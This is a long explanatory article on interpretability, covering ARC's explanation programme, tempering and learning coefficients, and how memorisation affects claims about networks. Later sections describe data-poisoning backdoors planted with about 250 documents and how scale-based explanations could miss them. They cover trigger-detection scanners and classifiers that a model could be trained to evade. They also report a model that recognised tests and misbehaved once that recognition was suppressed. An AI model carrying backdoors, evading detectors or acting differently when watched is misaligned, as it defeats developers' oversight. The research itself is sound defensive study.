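The tolerance doesn't reduce what the explanation has to contain, because the same explanation must work for every $\varepsilon$. With a loose tolerance, the program can ignore the mislabelled 7. With a tight enough one, it must also get the 7 right, which it can do by running for longer. In Christiano's account, endless unimportant details therefore add to the program's running time rather than to the explanation. This is why he thinks explaining the network no longer requires capacity allocation.

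Christiano adds the condition that the explanation is for typical questions about the network. A very specific question may need extra advice, roughly one bit for every bit it takes to specify the question. Picking out one passage from the 94 billion in OLMo's training data takes about 37 bits. An explanation could therefore meet ARC's standard and still need extra advice before the program could produce anything useful about the fan quotation.

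### Random networks

ARC has had most success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are random, and the inputs come from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

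The method estimates the network's average output without running any inputs through it, by tracking statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the units' activity, second-order ones measure how much the units vary and how they vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The cumulants of the inputs are known exactly. At each layer, the program calculates how the weights change the cumulants, then uses a polynomial approximation for the effect of the activation function (such as ReLU). The cumulants at the last layer give the estimated average.

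Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same error, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a fairly tight error tolerance. In tests on ReLU networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

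The method also worked well for rare outputs. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such output.

These results support only part of the principle. A random network has no memorised examples, and its explanation can be empty because it has no learned structure. The experiments show that a program can efficiently calculate what has no explanation. They don't test whether an explanation can capture what a network gains from training, or whether ARC can find such an explanation.

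### Trained networks

The evidence on trained networks is much more limited. Of the tiny networks in AlgZoo, the largest that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC estimated that accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units. ARC worked out what five of those units do, but couldn't turn this into a good enough estimate of the network's accuracy. It would consider matching sampling on this network a "major research breakthrough".

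In 2025, ARC also reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the final set of weights. Tracking a few low-order cumulants may fail here because training can make the higher-order ones large. ARC's explanation instead contains tables of coefficients that describe the function the network has learned, and it believes a program could build these tables during training. ARC still needed an efficient way to combine them into an estimate.

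Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may get worse as the weights stop being random.

Language models are harder still. Hilton describes experiments on estimating the probability of very unlikely outputs from transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. A method that used the model's internal activity beat simple sampling but did worse than more sophisticated sampling methods. Hilton says that ARC has not shown that the principle holds in realistic transformers.

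In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but again for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Real data

None of this work tests the part of the plan dealing with empirical regularities. The AlgZoo networks take lists of random numbers as input, so their inputs contain no facts such as "Obama" following "Barack". Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, although the problem now looks like a set of well-defined technical questions.

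Winer accepts that some facts can only come from observation, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than relationships. ARC would learn about the data by sampling but analyse the network by deduction. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve whose centre is unknown. A program can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the network's average output for that curve. The error shrinks at the same rate as with ordinary sampling but is smaller for any given number of samples.

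The two are treated differently because training has optimised the network to look good, and perhaps to deceive its developers, whereas nobody has optimised nature to do so. Winer notes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants examples in the training data. A planted example would look to ARC like any other brute fact, even though somebody chose it for its effect on the model.

Rare facts pose a further difficulty. Christiano expects to represent facts about the data with the same kind of flexible models that machine learning already uses. If Feldman is right that a learner must memorise examples from rare groups to predict well, this second model will have to memorise them too. ARC could then use the second model's record of the nightjar's label to derive the first network's behaviour, but the second model would duplicate much of what the first had memorised. Nobody has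 tested how large that record would be or whether it would match what the first network had learned.

Christiano thinks ARC could test the separation of data from computation fairly quickly once it can explain networks in fully specified settings, and expects that if the programme fails, it will probably fail there first. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi, writing before the plan changed, put the chance of the ambitious programme working at roughly zero, but said that a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would be extremely impressive.

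## How can an explanation be tied to a stated scale?

ARC wants one explanation that works at every tolerance, used by a program that runs longer to give a more accurate answer. In *Dmitry’s Koan*, Vaintrob instead proposes that the researcher first state how much error to allow, and this determines which circuits the explanation has to cover. This approach requires a rule for deciding which circuits matter at a given level of error, and a way to remove the others from a real network.

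### Three circuits and a cutoff

Most tasks have many approximate solutions, and the rougher ones are usually simpler. For an allowed error $\varepsilon$, let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the complexity of the simplest program $C$ that stays within it:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \min_C\,\{\,\text{complexity}(C) \;:\; \text{error}(C) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Information theorists call the graph of this function a rate-distortion curve. It never rises as the allowed error grows, because a program that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one. In Vaintrob's prefix example the curve is steep, because each further percentage point of accuracy requires 100 times as many stored prefixes as the last.

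For neural networks, Vaintrob prefers to measure complexity by how rare a solution is. If one in $2^{100}$ random settings of the weights performs the task, the task has a complexity of 100 bits.

Suppose a network consists of three independent circuits, with complexity and loss in arbitrary units.

| Circuit | Complexity | Loss reduction | Complexity per unit of loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
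| General rule | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Quotation | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Single training example | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

The last column is Vaintrob's version of the learning coefficient, a ratio that is low when a circuit is efficient. The general rule is the most complex of the three circuits but by far the most efficient. We can set a cutoff and keep only the circuits whose ratio is below it.

| Cutoff | Circuits kept | Total complexity | Loss reduction given up |
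|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | All three | 130 | 0 |
| Between 20 and 100 | General rule and quotation | 120 | 0.1 |
| Between 2 and 20 | General rule | 100 | 1.1 |
| Below 2 | None | 0 | 51.1 |

Each row correctly describes the same network at a different precision scale. If we allow an error of 0.5, the explanation must cover the quotation but can omit the single example. If we allow an error of 2, the general rule is enough.

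An explanation of the general rule alone accounts for 97.8% of the loss reduction. An explanation that covered all three circuits but got a small part of the general rule wrong could score the same. The cutoff distinguishes them, because it means that anything omitted would have added at least 20 units of complexity for each unit of loss it removed.

A cutoff doesn't find every point on the rate-distortion curve. If complexity is limited to 110 units, the best choice is the general rule and the single example, which gives up 1.0. No cutoff selects that pair, because any cutoff that admits the single example also admits the more efficient quotation. Real circuits also overlap. If the network uses its grammar to fill in parts of the quotation, as Du and colleagues' network used addition to produce corrupted sums, the quotation's complexity is 20 only when the grammar is already included. Vaintrob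 presents the whole picture as a simplification, calling it a "cartoon".

### Estimating complexity from the loss

Nobody has a list of a language model's circuits with their costs. But Watanabe's singular learning theory defines a related quantity that researchers can estimate from the loss alone. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above that of $w^*$. For very small $\varepsilon$, the theory predicts

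$$V(\varepsilon) \;\propto\; \varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number with only a minor effect. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives a simpler version, in which loosening the tolerance by a factor of $c$ multiplies the volume by $c^\lambda$. In a model with $d$ parameters whose loss rises quadratically in every direction around its minimum, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. In a neural network, $\lambda$ can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

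If $\lambda$ is 100, halving the tolerance makes suitable weights $2^{100}$ times rarer, so it takes another 100 bits to specify them. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the local version, treats complexity as the number of bits needed to specify the trained weights to within a given tolerance. Like the ratios in the table, $\lambda$ therefore measures the extra complexity needed to lower the loss, but it does so for each halving of the remaining error rather than for each fixed unit of loss.

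Some evidence suggests that the estimates track description length in real language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares them with how far the Pythia models can be compressed, for example by storing their weights less precisely. The two are closely correlated, and for some compression methods the relationship is linear.

### Tempering step by step

Tempering is the procedure for removing inefficient circuits from a real network. It draws random networks from the neighbourhood of the trained one and favours those with a low loss. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give the usual distribution:

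$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

$L_n(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ training samples. $\gamma$ controls how strongly the distribution favours weights close to $w^*$. $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so a higher temperature means a smaller $\beta$ and a weaker penalty on loss.

The product $n\beta$ acts as the cutoff. Suppose a circuit has a complexity of $C$ nats, so that settings of the weights in which it is broken outnumber those in which it works by a factor of $e^C$. If the circuit lowers the loss by $g$, each working setting is $e^{n\beta g}$ times as likely as a broken one. The circuit will usually survive if $n\beta g$ is greater than $C$, or in other words if its ratio $C/g$ is below $n\beta$. At $n\beta = 50$, the quotation's loss reduction is worth 50 nats and costs 20, so it survives. The single example's is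 worth 5 and costs 10, so it is lost. (This ignores $\gamma$ and assumes that the circuits are independent.)

To draw samples, researchers use Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{h}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \eta$$

where $h$ is the step size, $L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch, and $\eta$ is random noise with variance $h$. The gradient term pushes the weights towards a lower loss, and the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards the trained network. The noise keeps scrambling all the circuits. Those that matter a lot to the loss are repaired by the gradient, while those that matter little for their complexity stay broken.

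The researcher then measures the average loss of the sampled networks and adjusts $\beta$ until it reaches the chosen level. The same samples give an estimate of the learning coefficient:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

If $n\beta$ is 1,000 and the average loss rises by 0.2, the estimate is 200.

Finally, the researcher repeats the interpretability experiment on the sampled networks. *Memorization-generalization in practice*, another of Vaintrob's posts, predicts that the experiment will succeed if the circuits it relied on survived tempering and fail if tempering removed them. Vaintrob calls the procedure natural degradation, and estimates that it takes more compute than fine-tuning a network but less than retraining it.

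Damaging a network before studying it can remove confounding effects, such as memorised text and odd associations of the particular test sentences. Vaintrob gave this reason when a reader questioned studying a damaged network when the original is available. Physicists who want to study hydrogen atoms can similarly heat the gas until its molecules break apart. At a rough enough scale, a researcher might be able to explain all of the damaged network's loss, which is unrealistic for the original.

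*Dmitry's Koan* suggests using this in activation patching, where researchers copy a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. In one published experiment, the model answered the second prompt with information from the first, but only when the late layers were patched. This suggests that the early layers gather the context and the late layers only process it. However, patching also makes the model's predictions worse, so this account must leave out some of what the late layers do. Vaintrob would degrade the network and look for a level of degradation at which its loss on these prompts without patching matches its loss with late-layer patching. A match would support the account at that scale.

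### The scale set by the size of the dataset

Watanabe's derivation in singular learning theory sets the inverse temperature to $\beta = 1/\log n$, so the scale depends only on the number of training samples, $n$. With a million images, $n\beta$ is about 72,000. Learning the wrong label on the 7 lowers the average loss by 0.000003 nats, which offsets only 0.2 nats of complexity at this scale. Specifying one of ten labels takes at least 2.3 nats, so tempering should remove the memorised label. Vaintrob's *Memorization-generalization in practice* likewise places this temperature just above the scale of memorisation.

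The same reasoning gives a simple rule for repeated text. If storing a passage takes about as many nats as it saves each time the passage occurs, a passage with $k$ copies in the training data is kept when $k$ is greater than $\log n$. For 6 trillion tokens, $\log n$ is about 29, so the fan quotation, with its 30 or so copies, would be about at the threshold. This estimate is rough because it counts every token as an independent sample, but it suggests that the scale given by the theory would remove most text that appears only a few times and keep common boilerplate.

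Vaintrob doubts that this is the right scale for interpretability. If the dataset were ten times larger or smaller, the scale would change, but a network trained on MNIST, or a language model like BERT, would probably behave much the same.

Researchers don't always use this scale. Chen and Murfet report that other temperatures are more convenient because the sampler behaves better. In experiments on Pythia 6.9B, they set $n\beta$ to 10, $\gamma$ to 300 and the number of sampling steps to 100. Published coefficients therefore have a precision scale, but the researchers may have chosen it to make the sampler behave well rather than to suit what they wanted to explain.

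### The natural scale

Vaintrob instead proposes setting the scale by comparing the network with a much stronger one. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 nats per token and a far better model has a loss of 1.9 on the same text. The gap of 0.5 nats, which Vaintrob calls the natural scale, roughly measures how much the weaker model has failed to learn. No model could reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. One would then degrade the weaker model until its loss rose by the same amount, to 2.9, and count whatever behaviour survived as general.

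Under this definition, some behaviour that lowers the test loss would still count mostly as memorisation, which is how Vaintrob wants to classify the fan quotation.

A gap of 0.5 nats is large compared with what memorisation contributes. In the earlier example of one memorised token in a thousand, memorisation lowered the loss by only 0.005 nats, so degrading the model by 0.5 nats would remove far more than memorisation. Merullo and colleagues' edit to OLMo raised its loss by 0.18 nats and seriously damaged its arithmetic. Tempering may be a better way to select what to remove, but a natural scale of this size could easily exclude abilities that most people would want an explanation to cover.

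Vaintrob has nonetheless said that the natural scale is much too fine for most current interpretability experiments, whose explanations leave out far more of the loss. A scale can be too coarse for some purposes and still be finer than researchers can currently manage.

The natural scale also changes whenever someone trains a better model. If a new model reached a loss of 1.7 on the same text, the gap would grow from 0.5 to 0.7, and an explanation of the older network could leave out more than before, even though that network had not changed. The strongest model has no better model to be compared with. Models close to the best one have small gaps, so they would need the most precise explanations. That seems right if their advantage over weaker models lies in many small improvements.

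Vaintrob admits that the natural scale may not separate generalisation from memorisation well. The alternative is to look for a gap in the network's own spectrum of circuits. *Memorization-generalization in practice* predicts that, in simple networks, the learning coefficient will stay level over a range of temperatures and then jump as a new group of circuits starts to break. The length of each plateau would show how much the circuits at that efficiency contribute to the loss, and a jump would be an obvious place for a cutoff.

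Language models may have no such jumps. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob discusses the singular values of trained weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. Most of them shrink gradually, roughly in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$ for the $i$-th largest, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no clear gap between large and small values. If the efficiency of circuits varies as smoothly, the network will have no natural cutoff, and the researcher will have to choose one on other grounds.

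### Measurements on toy networks

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* provides the clearest test of whether the coefficient distinguishes memorising from generalising. Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob trained some networks to add modulo a prime $p$ and others on random tables of answers, which a network can only memorise. They used the temperature set by the size of the dataset.

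The estimated coefficient was close to $8p$ for the networks that had learned to add, and about $0.8p^2$ plus a constant for those that had memorised. Since the training data contained 80% of the $p^2$ possible pairs, the $0.8p^2$ term amounts to about one unit per memorised answer. At $p = 25$, leaving out the constant, the formulas give 200 for adding and 500 for memorising, and the difference grows with $p$.

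The measurements agreed well with theory, but not exactly. An ideal network should score $4p$, half the measured value. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the solutions near these networks may all need at least two copies of the addition circuit. The memorising networks followed the formula only up to $p = 25$; above that size, they had trouble fitting the whole table.

The coefficient also didn't depend much on the size of the network or on how many copies of the circuit it had learned. At $p = 53$, networks had between four and seven copies, but their coefficients were within about 10% of one another. This is encouraging for a measure of complexity, because redundant copies don't make the algorithm more complicated.

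These experiments compared different networks at one temperature. Vaintrob's proposal also requires the complexity of a single network to change with the scale. A later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, shows this in a network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 parameters, whose task is to output zero for every input. (SLT is singular learning theory.)

One can write the network's output as a sum of increasingly wiggly curves. The wigglier curves contribute less to the loss, so most of them are too small to matter at a coarse precision, but more of them count as the precision becomes finer. Vaintrob used a rough argument to predict that the coefficient would grow with the square of the logarithm of $n\beta$, and the results of the sampling experiment matched this prediction. Going from $n\beta = 1{,}000$ to $1{,}000{,}000$ should therefore make the coefficient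 about four times as large, even though the network and its task stay the same. Vaintrob warns that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable.

The post originally claimed that the coefficient would settle at 64. A commenter showed that the true limit is much lower, as Watanabe had also told Vaintrob by email. Vaintrob conceded this, but maintains that the coefficient would reach its limit only with an enormous amount of data, so the limit is of little use at realistic scales.

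### Measurements on individual examples

*Interpreting Complexity* reports an experiment that is closer to the question of which memorised examples an explanation can omit. Its method records how much the loss on each input rises during sampling, which gives a separate coefficient for every example:

$$\hat\lambda(x) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,w)] - \ell(x,w^*)\big)$$

where $\ell(x,w)$ is the loss on input $x$. Inputs that depend on fragile circuits should have high values.

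The experiment used a small MNIST classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The network had learned nearly all the wrong labels and also did well on new digits. The mislabelled digits had clearly higher coefficients than the others. Using the changes in each digit's loss during sampling, a separate simple classifier could pick out the mislabelled ones with more than 95% accuracy. In a network trained on correct labels only, the digits with the highest coefficients were mostly misshapen or ambiguous. Sampling 3,000 digits took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

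The results for a language model are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo on simple children's stories and a few strange passages, such as a sentence followed by a long string of zeros and ones. The four strange passages listed had coefficients between 270 and 364, while the ordinary stories were all below 220. But the model's loss on the strange passages before sampling was between 4.9 and 10.1. If these losses are in nats per token, they are far too high for memorised text. The high coefficients may partly reflect how unusual the passages were.

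*Interpreting Complexity* also varies the temperature. A small transformer learned both modular addition and modular multiplication, and the researchers grouped inputs whose losses rose and fell together during sampling. At one temperature, multiplication problems were grouped by features such as the number of digits or the presence of a zero, and at another by their answers. This suggests that different temperatures reveal different structure, but it doesn't establish which circuits break first. The post's explanation partly reverses Vaintrob's: high temperatures affect only the least efficient circuits, and low ones reach the more efficient ones. But under the sampling formula, a lower temperature penalises any rise in loss more heavily, so it should protect efficient circuits better.

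Chen and Murfet give a theoretical result for larger models. They break the statistics of text down into patterns of decreasing strength and prove that if the weak patterns barely affect the model's loss and its gradient, they also barely affect the estimated coefficient. Their bound on the effect shrinks as $n\beta$ falls, and they call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial". The proof requires that the gradient not change too quickly as the weights move. At their settings for Pythia 6.9B, the gradient's rate of change would have to stay below 30 throughout the sampled region.

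Researchers have varied the temperature in toy networks and measured which examples the networks get worse at most. None of these experiments set the temperature by the gap to a stronger model, or repeated a circuit analysis on the degraded network. Those steps would show whether Vaintrob's proposal helps explain a language model.

### Rescaling the loss

A commenter on *Memorization-generalization in practice* objected that the temperature shouldn't matter. In the sampling formula, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the loss everywhere. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the learning coefficient, so a temperature sweep should give the same number at every temperature.

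This is correct if the volume follows an exact power law. When $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the average loss of the sampled networks is $\lambda/(n\beta)$ above the minimum. Multiplying this excess by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$ at any temperature. Singular learning theory guarantees something close to this power law only when $\varepsilon$ is extremely small.

The law can fail at realistic precision. For example, the coefficient of the network that learned to output zero kept growing as the temperature fell. Vaintrob makes the same point about modular addition in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. A different theory, which treats the network's neurons statistically, predicts an irrational coefficient, whereas singular learning theory allows only rational ones.

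Even where the objection holds, it doesn't affect the degradation itself. Under an exact power law, halving $n\beta$ leaves the coefficient unchanged but doubles the average rise in loss. The sampled networks are still worse, and a researcher can still repeat an experiment on them, but would no longer be able to read a spectrum of circuits from the coefficient.

### Is loss the right yardstick?

A network's loss can change even when its answers don't. A classifier that chooses between two labels, is right 99% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.127 nats. Scaling up its logits until that probability is 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.056 nats without changing any answer. A gap in loss between two models might therefore be partly a difference in confidence. *Dmitry's Koan* mentions this problem and suggests measuring accuracy instead, which avoids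 it.

A more serious problem, which accuracy doesn't solve, is that both tempering and the ranking by curvature can make a general circuit look like memorisation if the test text rarely uses it. Suppose a language model has a general method for addition that adds 100 units of complexity and lowers the loss by 50 on arithmetic. If one token in a thousand is arithmetic, the average reduction is only 0.05, and the ratio of complexity to loss reduction is 2,000. Tempering would remove this method long before the circuit for a single training example, whose ratio is 100. The method's ratio would be only 2 if it were measured on a collection of arithmetic problems, and tempering would then remove it among the last.

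A stated scale is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also names the text used to measure the loss. Using several collections of text would help, but someone must then decide which abilities deserve their own collection, and researchers turned to the loss partly to avoid such decisions. Vaintrob expects that better measures exist for many purposes, and mentions Bushnaq's work on measures based on circuit size.

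Fine-tuning could also make the natural scale negative. Developers usually train a language model on a huge collection of text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions, which makes it worse at predicting ordinary text by an amount that is hard to foresee. A strong chat model could therefore have a higher loss than a weak model that hasn't been fine-tuned. Vaintrob proposes comparing only models that haven't been fine-tuned, or testing similarly fine-tuned models on text written by another such model. Vaintrob would also like someone to use natural degradation to measure how much generality a model loses in fine-tuning.

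### Why not use earlier versions of the network?

Degraded networks would be much easier to obtain from saved training checkpoints, which already exist for some models and have higher losses than the finished network. But networks sometimes memorise before they generalise, as in modular addition, so an early checkpoint may contain the memorised examples and lack the general algorithm, the opposite of what Vaintrob wants.

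Vaintrob's explanation is that training tends to find simple circuits first, and that their efficiency matters less. In the three-circuit example, the network would learn the single example first (complexity 10), then the quotation (20) and finally the general rule (100). Halfway through training, it could have both memorised circuits but not the general rule. No tempering cutoff would produce that combination, because tempering removes the circuits in the same order as training learns them.

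This reply protects tempering from the objection only if the sampler behaves as the theory assumes. The sampler has to move far enough from the trained weights to break the inefficient circuits without breaking the efficient ones, and 100 steps with a strong pull back towards those weights may not move it far enough. Panickssery and Vaintrob note that the sampler failed to converge in an earlier experiment on a large MNIST network. A researcher can test this in a small network by adding mislabelled examples to the training data and checking that tempering removes the memorisation of them before it harms performance on new examples. This is harder to test in a language model, where it is less clear which circuits should break first.

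## Which claims need memorised examples to be covered?

A stated scale fixes how much error an explanation may contain, but the researcher's claim about the network determines whether that is precise enough. A researcher can ignore almost everything a network has memorised when claiming that it contains a certain mechanism, but not when claiming that it contains nothing dangerous.

### Claims about what a network contains and usually does

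The claim that a language model has induction heads does not need to cover memorised examples, because nothing stored elsewhere in the model could make it false. A researcher can support the claim by disabling the heads and showing that the model gets worse at continuing patterns from earlier in the text. Memorised text matters only for the choice of test. The model might complete a famous quotation from memory, so the researcher should use patterns of random tokens that the model has never seen.

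Claims this modest can still be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, late 2025) gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Using a single pair of prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They did this without explaining anything the model had memorised.

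A researcher who claims that a mechanism produces some behaviour on typical inputs must also say which inputs are typical. In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads complete sentences like the one about Sara and Courtney, and the evidence for this covers sentences built from similar templates. If the names were Romeo and Juliet, the model might instead use what it memorised about the play. If it did, and one sentence in 1,000 had such a famous pair, the claim would still be true of typical sentences but not of every sentence.

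The test also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a strict version in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from late 2025. Gao's group sets everything outside a circuit to its average over the whole pretraining distribution, the general text that a model first learns from. An average over the task's own prompts would keep whatever those prompts share, such as the presence of two people and a gift. The stricter average removes this shared information, but the claim still covers only inputs from the task.

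A claim about typical inputs loses little by leaving out a list of unrelated memorised passages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between how well an explanation fits the data researchers used to build it and how well it works on new data. A list of memorised passages would seldom help an explanation work on new text.

### A rare trigger from 250 documents

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot has no hidden trigger that would make it ignore its safety rules. This claim covers every possible input, including those nobody has tried. If the chatbot behaves well on a million random prompts, the company can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million prompts of that kind. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, and any one of them could be the trigger.

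Very little training data can create such a trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to teach them to write gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The successfully poisoned models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

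Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, even with 100 times as much clean data. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers learned in pretraining survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

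The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That percentage doesn't measure the harm they could do, because an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt. Rare behaviour can also be harmful without an attacker. For example, a model might have memorised the wrong dose of a rarely used drug from one web page, and the error would matter a great deal to the few people who asked about it.

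### Is a trigger a memorised example or a general rule?

Removing one of the 250 documents would probably change little, so each would get a low memorisation score, like each copy of the fan quotation, even though removing all of them would remove the behaviour. But the model does more than repeat these documents, since it also produces gibberish after new prompts that end with the trigger. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, presumably using the German it already knew. Similar-looking phrases generally did not cause the switch.

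The model has therefore memorised a specific phrase that triggers a general behaviour. The circuit is fairly general in the sense that it works on varied inputs, because almost any text can come before the phrase. But if generality means frequent use, the circuit belongs with the memorised examples. A description of those examples as a class could then be true and still omit that one of the stored phrases changes what the model does next.

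If error is measured on a scale based on loss, an explanation could easily omit the trigger. The poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Even if knowing the trigger saved the 13-billion-parameter model 5 nats on each of those tokens, which is a generous assumption, its average training loss would fall by 0.000008 nats. That is not much more than the 0.000003 nats that a network saves by storing the mislabelled 7. On new text without the trigger, the model would save nothing. An explanation with an allowed error as small as 0.001 nats could therefore leave the trigger out.

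Tempering might preserve the trigger's circuit, because it compares a circuit's benefit with its complexity. By the earlier rule of thumb, tempering at the scale set by the dataset's size preserves text with more than $\log n$ copies, or about 26 for 260 billion tokens. If the circuit reduces the loss on each poisoned document by about as many nats as the trigger takes to store, 250 documents are easily enough. But this assumes that the researcher measures the loss on data that include the poison. Only about one document in 600,000 is poisoned, if the others are of similar length, so a sample of a few thousand would probably contain none. On such a sample, the circuit adds complexity with no benefit, so tempering would not preserve it.

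### Searching for what nobody has seen

Memorisation can also help researchers find a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorised poisoned examples from a model and looks for phrases that recur in them. It flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, though it is designed mainly for fixed triggers and offers no guarantee. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies another method to a model with a planted trigger. The phrases it ranked highest closely resembled the trigger, although none of them set it off. An auditor would then have a strong lead even without observing any misbehaviour.

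Researchers may be able to rule out a behaviour without listing every memorised example, because any trigger must act through the circuits that produce the behaviour. For example, to show that nothing makes a model switch to German unprompted, a researcher could try to account for everything that activates its German-writing circuits and leave the other memorised material undescribed. This only works if the behaviour is well defined and the researcher has found every circuit that can produce it.

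Some evidence suggests that looking for the behaviour instead of the trigger can work. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity predicted almost perfectly when test models with planted triggers would misbehave. Some of these classifiers were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. But someone who knew about such a classifier could train a model to evade it.

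### Claims about private and copyrighted text

Claims about stored text are about memorised examples. Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B stores much of *The Da Vinci Code*, and they did not need to find a circuit or examine anything else the model had memorised. The claim that a model stores nobody's private phone number is much harder to support, because one stored number makes it false, even if no prompt has yet made the model produce that number.

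An average over the whole training set could hide the privacy risk to the few people whose records are unusual. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that, in networks trained with some wrong labels, the mislabelled examples had consistently high influence when the networks used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal activity. According to the paper, this suggests that such networks memorise rare examples disproportionately.

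Claims to have deleted something from a model also need evidence about its weights. Barez and colleagues warn that conventional methods for making a model forget a concept often only suppress it, and that the model may relearn it later. A chatbot that no longer gives out a phone number may therefore still have the number stored in its weights.

A copyright dispute may depend on which documents a model learned from. When there are many near-copies, a memorisation score for one document can't show this. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) instead treats influence as a distribution over training examples. For the fan quotation, this could also show what the other copies contributed.

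### Tracing an output to its training examples

Influence functions are a way to estimate those contributions from a finished network. They can show where memorised content came from without describing the circuit that stores it, which makes them a possible substitute when the circuit is too messy to explain. For a training example $z$ and an output of interest $z'$, the usual formula is

$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

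The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how training on $z$ pushes the weights. $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and its inverse estimates how far the weights move in response, which is less in directions where the loss curves more sharply. $\nabla L(z')$ converts this movement into a change in the loss on $z'$. A high score means that training on $z$ probably made $z'$ more likely.

Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 in each of two directions, a steep one with a curvature of 10 and a flat one with a curvature of 0.1. The steep direction adds 0.1 to the score and the flat one adds 10. The formula therefore gives great weight to flat directions, where Merullo and colleagues found much of OLMo's memorised text. In practice, researchers have to approximate and adjust $H$, so the effect is less extreme.

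Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They first chose six famous passages that a model could complete, and for each one the most influential training texts contained the exact passage. When they examined an AI assistant's ordinary responses, they found no clear cases of copying. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on these responses. But Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that the influence of any single text was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. If the model were reciting one text, that text's influence would be much larger.

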